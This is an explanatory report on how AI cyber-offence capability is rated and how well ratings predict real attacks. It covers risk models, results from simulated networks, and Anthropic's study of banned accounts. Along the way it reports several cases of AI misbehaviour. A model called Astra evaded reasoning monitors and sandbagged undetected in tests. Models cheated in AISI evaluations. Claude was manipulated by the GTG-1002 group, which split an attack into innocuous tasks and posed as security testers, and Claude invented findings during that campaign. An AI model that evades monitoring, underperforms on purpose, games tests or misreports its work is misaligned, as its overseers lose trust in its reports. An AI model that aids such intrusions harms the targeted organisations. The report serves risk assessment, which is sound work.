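The *Safety case template for frontier AI* also lists "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument. A company under commercial pressure might choose tests that its model is likely to fail. A government might have private data that it could use to train the same model to be a better attacker. Criminals might invent a type of attack that nobody thought to test. The developer would then have to notice the attacks after release and respond before they caused serious harm.

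If an argument depends on five independent claims and the developer is 95 per cent confident in each, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). The template treats its claims as either true or false, but suggests that future versions could attach probabilities to them.

An inability argument fails once the model passes the tests. The tests may be easier than a real attack, so passing them does not prove that the model is dangerous. The developer can look for harder tests that the model still fails, but those failures would support only a narrower claim about harder attacks. The developer needs a different kind of argument for a model like Astra, which has already found and exploited zero-days in hardened software.

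The template describes two alternatives. A control argument is that safeguards prevent harm even though the model is capable of it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model will behave well even when it could do otherwise. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra uses both. Access limits and monitoring support the control argument, and the tests with tempting targets support the trustworthiness argument.

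Both alternatives are harder to support than inability was for the models of 2024. One of OpenAI's monitors checks the model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intent. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in this reasoning, and could sometimes evade its internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could also deliberately perform badly without being detected. This also weakens inability arguments, because a future model might fail a test on purpose. The 2024 template included this possibility but described it as very unlikely for the models of the time.

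Developers of open-weight models have fewer options, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. A developer who wants to release a strong open-weight model therefore still depends heavily on showing that it can't do serious harm.

### Turning ability into expected harm

Developers can use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to determine how much harm the safeguards need to prevent. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate expected annual harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack.

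An invented example shows how moderate increases in each factor can multiply:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | How the grades could inform it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times | Greater autonomy and tool use let less skilled people attack |
| Attacks per attacker | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times | Greater autonomy lets one person run several attacks at once |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times | Better reasoning and tool use get the attacker past more obstacles |
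| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times | Better reasoning may help the attacker find more valuable data |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $45 million | 4.5 times | |

With AI, the attackers' attempts rise from 1,000 to 2,250 and their successes from 50 to 180. Expected harm rises to 4.5 times its original level, although no single factor doubles.

Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to work out how much each factor contributes. A factor's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. In this example, the chance of success accounts for 31 per cent of the rise (ln 1.6 / ln 4.5), the number of attackers and the number of attacks for 27 per cent each, and the damage for 15 per cent.

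These estimates can't be based on the three grades alone, because every factor also depends on attackers and victims. If companies in the example improved their defences so that only 2 per cent of AI-assisted attacks succeeded, the expected harm would fall from $45 million to about $11 million, even if the model stayed the same.

An average can also hide the worst outcomes. A 4.5 per cent chance of one attack that costs $1 billion has the same expected harm as 180 successful attacks that cost $250,000 each. Many safety policies focus mainly on the first kind of risk. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, counts attacks on critical infrastructure as catastrophic if they cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson and colleagues. A policy that limits expected harm would also need a separate limit on the chance of very large losses.

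### Nine models of cyber risk

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, each for a particular type of attacker and attack. They rank operations from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the highest-priority operations of the most capable states).

| Level | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and business email fraud |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords; breaking into networks with phishing and password-stealing malware |
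| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that changes its form |

For each model, the researchers first estimated the harm attackers would cause with little or no help from AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. They then divided the attack into the ATT&CK stages that had to succeed, and multiplied together each stage's chance of success, given success at the one before. If the stages have chances of 90, 40 and 50 per cent, AI that raises the 40 per cent stage to 60 per cent increases the whole attack's chance of success from 18 to 27 per cent. Making the 90 per cent stage certain increases it only to 20 per cent.

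The researchers then linked these chances to results on two benchmarks: Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. For example, they would describe a BountyBench task and ask how likely an attacker would be to get into a company if an AI could solve that task and all the easier ones. This step brings the capability grade into the calculation, and it relies on judgement because nobody has enough data on real attackers to calculate the answer.

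Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for ransomware against a small company. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five benchmark tasks, each expert had to make up to 50 estimates per round. Because this took so much time, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts to make the estimates for the other eight models. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

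Multiplying everyone's best guesses would give a misleading total. People tend to report the most likely value, which can be far below the average when very large losses are possible. For damage, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If damage could be from $50,000 to $2 million and is most likely to be $200,000, the average is $475,000, more than twice the most likely amount.

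The researchers therefore used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. In each run, the computer picks an expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run avoids mixing a pessimist's estimates with an optimist's. One run might have 120 attackers making 8 attacks each, with a 6 per cent chance of success and $150,000 of damage per successful attack, for a total of about $8.6 million. Another might have 200 attackers making 20 attacks each, with a 10 per cent chance of success and $400,000 of damage, for a total of $160 million. After many runs, the results show the average harm and how likely much larger losses are.

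### What the risk models found

With the best AI of 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine risk models, and phishing had the largest increase. Expected harm rose further when the researchers assumed an AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across all the models. The number of attacks per attacker was never the main factor, which is surprising because people often cite scale as the chief danger of autonomous AI. The simulated experts expected attackers to run short of infrastructure or attract the police if they attacked much more often.

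Expected harm fell in the other two models, for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. It fell partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable AI would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off some of the largest possible losses and lowered the average. At least some of the fall therefore came from the method rather than from any effect of AI on attackers.

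The ransomware model used both human and simulated experts, so their estimates can be compared. Their probability estimates differed by only 6 per cent on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the factors multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The eight models without human estimates may therefore understate the danger. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense when that AI could also solve all the easier ones.

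Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their risk models. The models are more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who disagree about whether an AI system is "too dangerous" can use them to find out whether they differ over the number of criminals, the chance of a break-in or the cost of recovery, and then look for evidence on that point.

The benchmarks also limit how long these risk models will be useful. Leading AI systems have saturated Cybench, so a newer system can't raise any estimate that depends on it. The researchers would need a harder benchmark and new expert estimates based on it. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so their models can't be used to estimate how much harm OpenAI's access limits prevent unless those limits are added as another factor.

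### Updating estimates with a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues propose basing thresholds on Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use to organise their calculations. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to the others it affects. Each fact has a probability that depends on the facts pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, a program updates the probabilities throughout the network.

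Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent can reliably avoid detection. Attacks succeed 30 per cent of the time if it can and 5 per cent if it cannot, so the overall chance of success is 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05). The agent then passes an evasion test. Agents with the ability pass this test 80 per cent of the time, and agents without it pass 10 per cent of the time. The chance that this agent has the ability is now:

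(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67 per cent

The overall chance of a successful attack rises to about 22 per cent. A yes-or-no threshold would record only that the agent had passed. The network also accounts for possible errors in the test and shows how much the result matters for an attack. An assessor could add facts about the world, such as how many companies have installed a better alarm system, and see how the risk changes.

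This addresses Jackson and colleagues' main objection to thresholds based on ability alone, which is that the same ability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another. They also object to treating a model as safe just below a cut-off and dangerous just above it. With a network, a regulator could set a limit on the probability of serious harm and track how close a model is to it. The regulator could also vary one fact at a time to see which defence or new ability would change the risk most.

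The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. Companies rarely publish details of attacks, experts disagree about threats that have not yet happened, and security firms may exaggerate the threats their products address. There is also no set of past AI disasters to check a network's predictions against. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining several sources and revising the network's structure as attacks change.

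Networks are also slow to build. Murray and colleagues needed weeks or months of experts' time to estimate the factors in a model, whereas OpenAI tightened its security within days of the first worrying results on Astra. A capability threshold is therefore the better trigger for urgent precautions. A network would be more useful between releases, when a company could use it to check whether the threshold is in the right place and whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Someone would still have to decide how much risk to allow. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is a decision for society, and that the people the attacks would harm have little control over the companies that create the risk.

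## How well ratings predict success in simulated networks

A capability threshold or risk model is useful only if systems with better ratings get further in attacks. Testers can check this safely in cyber ranges by measuring how far an agent gets. Evaluators rarely publish separate grades for autonomy, reasoning and tool use alongside range results, so most of the evidence concerns scores on short tasks such as CTFs, which draw on all three.

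### The arithmetic of long attacks

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has the same chance, p, of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent and the agent gets one try at each, its chance of completing the attack is:

P(whole attack) = p^32

An agent that succeeds at 95 per cent of single steps would complete 19 per cent of attacks, while one that succeeds at 99 per cent would complete 72 per cent. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second would complete nearly four times as many attacks.

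If an agent can try each step up to k times, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing a step rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per try | Whole attack, one try per step | Whole attack, up to three tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 42% |
| 90% | 3% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | Over 99.9% |

The last column is too optimistic, because an agent that fails through a misunderstanding will often fail the same way again. Retries also use up tokens, and a failed attempt can do damage, for example by locking an account.

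The steps aren't independent either. Suppose an agent understands the network well in half its runs and succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time, but misunderstands it in the other half and succeeds 91 per cent of the time. Its average is still 95 per cent per step, but it completes 39 per cent of attacks, compared with 19 per cent if every step in every run had a 95 per cent chance of success.

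Alternative routes also make success more likely. If an agent can try two independent ways past an obstacle, and each works 60 per cent of the time, it gets past 84 per cent of the time. But if the agent cannot do a step that has no alternative, the attack always fails, however good the agent is at the other 31 steps. The only way to find out how these effects balance is to run whole attacks.

### Seven models on two ranges

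AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. In The Last Ones, the agent has to take over a company network of about 20 machines through a 32-step attack. In Cooling Tower, it has to carry out a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it.

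With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Each generation of models got further than the previous one on the same budget.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also increased the number of completed steps by up to 59 per cent, and an attacker needs no technical skill to do this. As in AISI's tests on short tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of progress levelling off.

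Finishing the range by increasing the token budget alone would have been expensive. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, 6.2 more than with 10 million, or about 1.9 more per doubling. If the pattern had continued, the model would have needed nearly 400 times as many tokens to average all 32 steps. A 100-million-token run cost about $85, so each of these longer runs would have cost around $32,000.

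The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of progress, because some steps are much longer than others. The best single run in the study reached 22 of the 32 steps, which is 69 per cent of them. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43 per cent of the time. (It later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.)

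Models did worse on Cooling Tower even though it has far fewer steps. The newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

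Mythos Preview's scores on short tasks would have predicted this poorly. It succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at AISI's expert-level CTFs. At that success rate for each of the range's 32 steps, it would complete the whole attack about once in 24,000 attempts. Its actual success rate was much higher, presumably because many of the steps are easier than an expert-level CTF and the agent can retry the ones it fails.

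The failed attempts also suggest that some steps were harder than others. If three attempts reached step 32 and the average over all ten was 22, the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an agent completed the whole chain 30 per cent of the time, its failed attempts would stop after about 12 steps on average. A few hard steps late in the attack would explain the difference, though seven failures are too few to be sure.

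By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

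These numbers are too small to rank the two models with confidence. If both had the same true success rate and each made ten attempts, a gap of at least three successes could appear about a quarter of the time. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview is uncertain for the same reason. The difference from earlier models is much clearer, because none of them had completed the range.

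Cooling Tower also shows that a model can fail a test before reaching the skill the test was designed to measure. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that come before the control system. Their failures were therefore weak evidence about whether they could attack industrial equipment, and would not have justified a low rating for that skill.

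### Zero Energy

AISI planted weaknesses in both of these ranges and arranged them so that a sufficiently capable attacker can get from one to the next. It built Zero Energy without such a route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to find out whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves in a network that security specialists have reviewed.

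AISI spent five months working on the range with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Help Net Security describes a network with three separately administered parts, for corporate systems, management and research. Its defenses include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. The agents were told to gain administrative control of the research part, but they had no hints or internet access.

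AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a complete split between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. The chance of that would be less than 5 per cent if its true success rate were below about 78 per cent, but it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds.

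A pass-or-fail rating would not show the difference between the two Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job in about a third of the time and at about 40 per cent of the cost, so an attacker with a fixed budget could attempt about two and a half times as many networks.

The result again depended on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which would buy about 22 million tokens at the same price per token. If AISI had limited the runs to 10 million tokens, as it did in some earlier tests, it would probably have concluded that the model could not solve the range.

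### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

The most awkward problem is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing ones. They still had no login details, but AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence of what the Astra models can do inside a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test both starting positions.

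The error does less damage to the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

Other conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users of the public versions could not expect the same results. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and no people or AI systems were watching for intrusions or responding to them.

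The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most companies. Because it had no cloud services, it is hard to say how the models would do in a typical modern company. The lack of old systems may have made the network harder to break into, since those are often the easiest way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Haigh also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

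AISI regards the results as a minimum. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all have improved them.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and GPT-6 Astra as Critical before AISI published its results, and those ratings put the models in the right order. But the one-level difference didn't indicate that Sol would fail every run while Astra succeeded in all of them.

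### Comparing short tasks with whole attacks

In April 2025, AI teams competed against 403 human teams in a hacking competition. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the humans, but did far worse than humans on the final multi-step ones. A score based on the easy challenges would not have shown this gap.

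AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* offers a more useful comparison because it tests the same models on 70 short tasks and on The Last Ones. It matches each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, an older model |
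| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model |

Both open-weight models did worse on the range than their short-task scores predicted, but those scores still gave a better estimate than the models' release dates would have. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview, but did much worse on The Last Ones. Among leading closed models, newer ones have usually done better on everything, so their short-task scores may predict little more than their release dates do.

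AISI has many more short tasks than ranges, so it treats the range comparison as weaker evidence. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the model may have lacked a particular hacking skill or been unable to keep planning over such a long attack.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra runs would help if the model failed mostly by chance, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

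### Ranking six systems on AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published comparison. It tested six pairings of a model with a coding agent on two kinds of task. In the web tests, each system received the address of a real web application and had to find and exploit as many flaws as it could. The 15 applications had 110 known flaws. In the range tests, each system started from one entry point and had to take over as much of a simulated company network as possible. The eight networks had 156 machines, including 113 decoys.

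Each system made three attempts at every task, with a limit of two hours. It could take up to 150 steps in the web tests and 500 in the range tests. The table gives the average success rates without hints.

| Model and coding agent | Web tests | Range tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max in Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% |
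| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi-2.6 in Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The two columns rank the systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.99, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The web tests are harder and more open-ended than a typical CTF, but they don't require a system to get from one machine to the next. The correlation is therefore good evidence that systems that succeed at separate tasks also tend to succeed in longer attacks.

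The rank correlation falls to about 0.61 in the single-attempt results that Liu and colleagues also publish. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, drops from second place on the web tests to a tie for fourth on the range tests. Averaging three attempts removes some of the luck, but with only six systems, even the higher correlation could be partly due to chance.

The web tests were also a poor guide to how much the models would differ on the ranges. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 1.5 percentage points on the web tests and by 16.7 points on the ranges. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 range trials, but Liu and colleagues left those trials out of its score, so refusals do not directly account for the gap.

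The failed attacks help explain this. The systems spent much of their effort on machines with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would decide which ones were worth attacking. They were also poor at using what they had captured. On one network, agents took over the company's internal wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords they needed to reach the next system. The web tests hardly measure either ability.

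Results also varied between attempts by the same system. GPT-5.5 failed to exploit one service with a standard hacking tool, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit and succeeded.

Even within the web tests, success fell as the route to a flaw became longer. GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the flaws that were two interactions from the starting page but only 11 per cent of those that were six away. On average, its success rate fell by about a quarter with each extra interaction. Distance is probably not the whole explanation, because some of the deeper flaws may also have been harder to recognise.

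Some short-task scores are also wrong because models cheat. In AISI's tests, models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. If cheated runs count as successes, a difference like this could reverse the order of two models whose scores are only a few points apart.

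### When an expert makes the plan

An agent carrying out a whole attack has to decide for itself what to do next, which short tasks usually don't require. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, tested how much this matters with two attacks, of nine and ten steps, on a live network of Windows machines. In each, an agent that already controlled one machine had to reach a protected file on another.

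In one condition, a human expert gave the agent the list of steps and a test for whether each had succeeded. In the most demanding condition, the agent received only the goal and had to make its own list. The table shows how many tasks each model completed in its best run.

| Model | Attack 1, expert's plan | Attack 1, agent's plan | Attack 2, expert's plan | Attack 2, agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
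| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 11 |

Three models scored perfectly on the first attack when they followed the expert's plan, but their results differed widely when they worked alone. A tester who gave them the steps one at a time would have had no reason to rate Claude Sonnet 4.5 above GPT-5.1.

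The table also shows that an attack's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. The second attack has ten steps, only one more than the first, but no model completed more than six, even with the expert's plan. Mamun and colleagues made this attack harder by requiring the agent to move through the network in several stages.

The exact scores for the agents' own plans deserve little weight. Each agent wrote its own task list, so one that chose easy tasks could score higher than one that chose hard ones. The table also gives the best of several runs, and the models used far fewer tokens than in AISI's tests. The longest run used about 1.25 million, compared with up to 100 million on The Last Ones.

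The logs show that retries and alternative routes can overcome failed steps, but retries don't always work. One agent needed nine attempts to complete a step. Another made 15 attempts at a step, using about 260,000 tokens, and never succeeded. In a third condition, where the agent divided the goal into a structured list of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of its 20 tasks but reached the protected file by a different route. A rating that required every planned step would have counted this as a failure, although the attack achieved its aim.

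Mamun and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, CAIBench, which found that performance on isolated tasks did not reliably predict success in whole operations. In the studies here, that applies more to systems' exact scores than to their ranking. Short tasks can usually separate a leading model from one a year older. They are much less reliable for models with similar scores, and they give little idea of how much further one system will get than another in a whole operation.

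### Why ratings miss sudden jumps

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI had raised its forecasts of AI's cyber abilities repeatedly during the year, but progress still exceeded them. GPT-6 Astra came out about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not solve the range at all.

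A modest improvement can produce a jump like this when an attack has many steps. If a new model's chance of success at each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, its chance of completing a 32-step attack with one try per step rises from 3 to 72 per cent. By this point, scores on short tests are often close to the maximum. In Irregular's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once.

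A jump in success can also come from one new ability. A model that can do every step of an attack except one will complete no attacks, and its rating may match that of a model that lacks ten of the necessary skills. Improving at that one step would let the first model finish but would barely help the second.

A low token limit can also hide progress until someone raises it, as AISI has found.

Counting the steps a model completes gives some warning before any model can complete a whole attack. When no model had yet finished The Last Ones, the best run had already reached step 22, and Opus 4.6 was averaging 16 steps with a large budget. Zero Energy gives less warning because it has no planted route, and so no fixed list of steps to count.

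Testers can also measure how much each obstacle limits a system by removing one at a time. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 detailed hints about the weaknesses in each network, its success rate on the ranges rose from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent. On the web tests, hints about the location and type of the flaws raised its success rate from 16.1 to 33.0 per cent. A future model that was better at exploring could make similar gains without the hints.

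The same approach could help with models that always stall at one point. GLM-5.2 gets stuck at step 11 of The Last Ones, so AISI could start it just after that step, with everything it would have gained by then. If the model completed most of the remaining steps, a small improvement might be enough for it to finish the attack. If it soon stalled again, its failure at step 11 would be less likely to be an isolated weakness.

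## What ratings miss about real attacks

Even a capable AI system gives an attacker only part of what an attack needs. Somebody also has to pick a target, pay for servers, stay hidden long enough and make use of what the attack obtains. People who infer a serious threat from a high rating usually assume that attackers can already do these things. Cyber ranges can't test that assumption, because testers choose the target and usually leave out the defenders. Records of real misuse and experiments with human participants provide some evidence on whether it holds.

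### How Anthropic scored 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had banned more accounts than this. The three researchers kept those with enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, and recorded 13,873 uses of its techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts, which Guru and colleagues describe as follows:

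| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | The user's intent, technical sophistication and efforts to avoid detection, plus other intelligence about them |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the harm, and how easily the interface lets it automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm that the AI contributed to |

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to find the accounts that most needed attention. Suppose a user with clear criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware, but investigators find no victim. If the three parts score 28, 30 and 0, they add up to 58 but multiply to 0. Multiplication would hide this account while Anthropic could still prevent an attack. It would also hide a beginner who accidentally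 produced a self-spreading exploit.

Because the score is a sum, it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. A score of 58 does not mean a 58 per cent chance of breaking in. A gang that enters a hospital's network with a bought password and uses Claude only to polish the ransom note could do enormous damage and still score low.

### What marked the riskiest accounts

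Technical sophistication and the number of techniques used were both weak guides to an attacker's risk score, although security analysts often judge attackers by them. Technical sophistication had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the whole score. Squared, these correlations mean that each measure accounts for only 7 or 8 per cent of the variation.

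The best single marker of high risk was using AI for lateral movement inside a breached network. Only 54 accounts did this, and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The highest-risk users were also three to five times as likely as the rest to use AI for certain other tasks inside a network, such as extracting stored passwords. Using AI to prepare for attacks was far more common but a much weaker marker. About two-thirds of all users had Claude help with malware, and techniques for avoiding detection were about as common among low-risk users as among high-risk ones.

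Part of the result for lateral movement may come from the scoring. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement and a few similar activities carry the highest risk weight per user in their system. They removed sophistication from the score before testing how well sophistication predicted the rest, but the averages for lateral movement use the full score. The finding is still plausible, because a user already inside a network is closer to causing harm than one who is still writing malware.

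The way Anthropic found the accounts also limits the results. Attackers who hid their purpose well, or who used an open-weight model on their own computers, are missing. If the banned accounts are more alike than attackers in general, the correlations will be too low. Statisticians estimate this effect with the formula:

r among banned accounts = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all attackers, and u is the spread of sophistication among banned accounts divided by the spread among all attackers. If r and u were both 0.5, the correlation among banned accounts would be 0.28, which matches the published figure. The value of u is unknown, so skill could matter a good deal more than the study suggests.

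Users who had only the chat window scored about the same as those with agentic coding tools, even though agentic tools earn more points under the formula. But 80 per cent of the accounts misused Claude Code, so few users were left for comparison. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 34 per cent in the first half of the year to about 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise.

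### GTG-1002 and its ordinary list of techniques

GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, is the hardest case for ratings based on skills or techniques. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, more than the median of 16 but fewer than several low-risk users.

The group's tools were ordinary too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a toolkit made up mostly of open-source scanners, password crackers and similar programs. The group itself built a scaffold that connected these programs to Claude Code. The scaffold split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually, and it tracked progress over several days. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

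People approved the most important steps, including the first use of an exploit, the use of stolen passwords to reach more systems, and the final choice of data to take. These approvals took little time. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of AI work, one person could supervise about 24 such sequences at once if the reviews never overlapped.

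An autonomy rating would have flagged the system GTG-1002 used in this campaign only if it measured what the system could do unaided. Shahriar and colleagues used a four-level scale of delegation, on which a system that needs approval at critical points is at Level 2. That would put GTG-1002's system below the 39 research systems for attack that reached Level 3, many of which have run only in a sandbox. Measuring how many hours of useful work the system did between approvals would have shown the danger more clearly.

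The ability to combine tools would have been the next best sign, because the agent passed results from one program to another across a whole intrusion. Reasoning would have been a less clear sign. The agent adapted to systems it had not expected, but it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

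Even with the right axes, a rating would have helped only if the tester had rated Claude inside the group's own scaffold. Most of the other banned users also had Claude Code, so a rating of that product alone would have been the same for the group as for them.

A high grade would also have been little help in predicting how often the group succeeded. It attacked about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions. The invented findings may have caused some of the failures, and good defences may have caused others. The campaign is a poor test of whether AI ability alone is enough for a successful attack, because this attacker was well resourced, chose its own targets and apparently had other teams ready to take over the access it gained.

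### What novices could do with chatbots and agents

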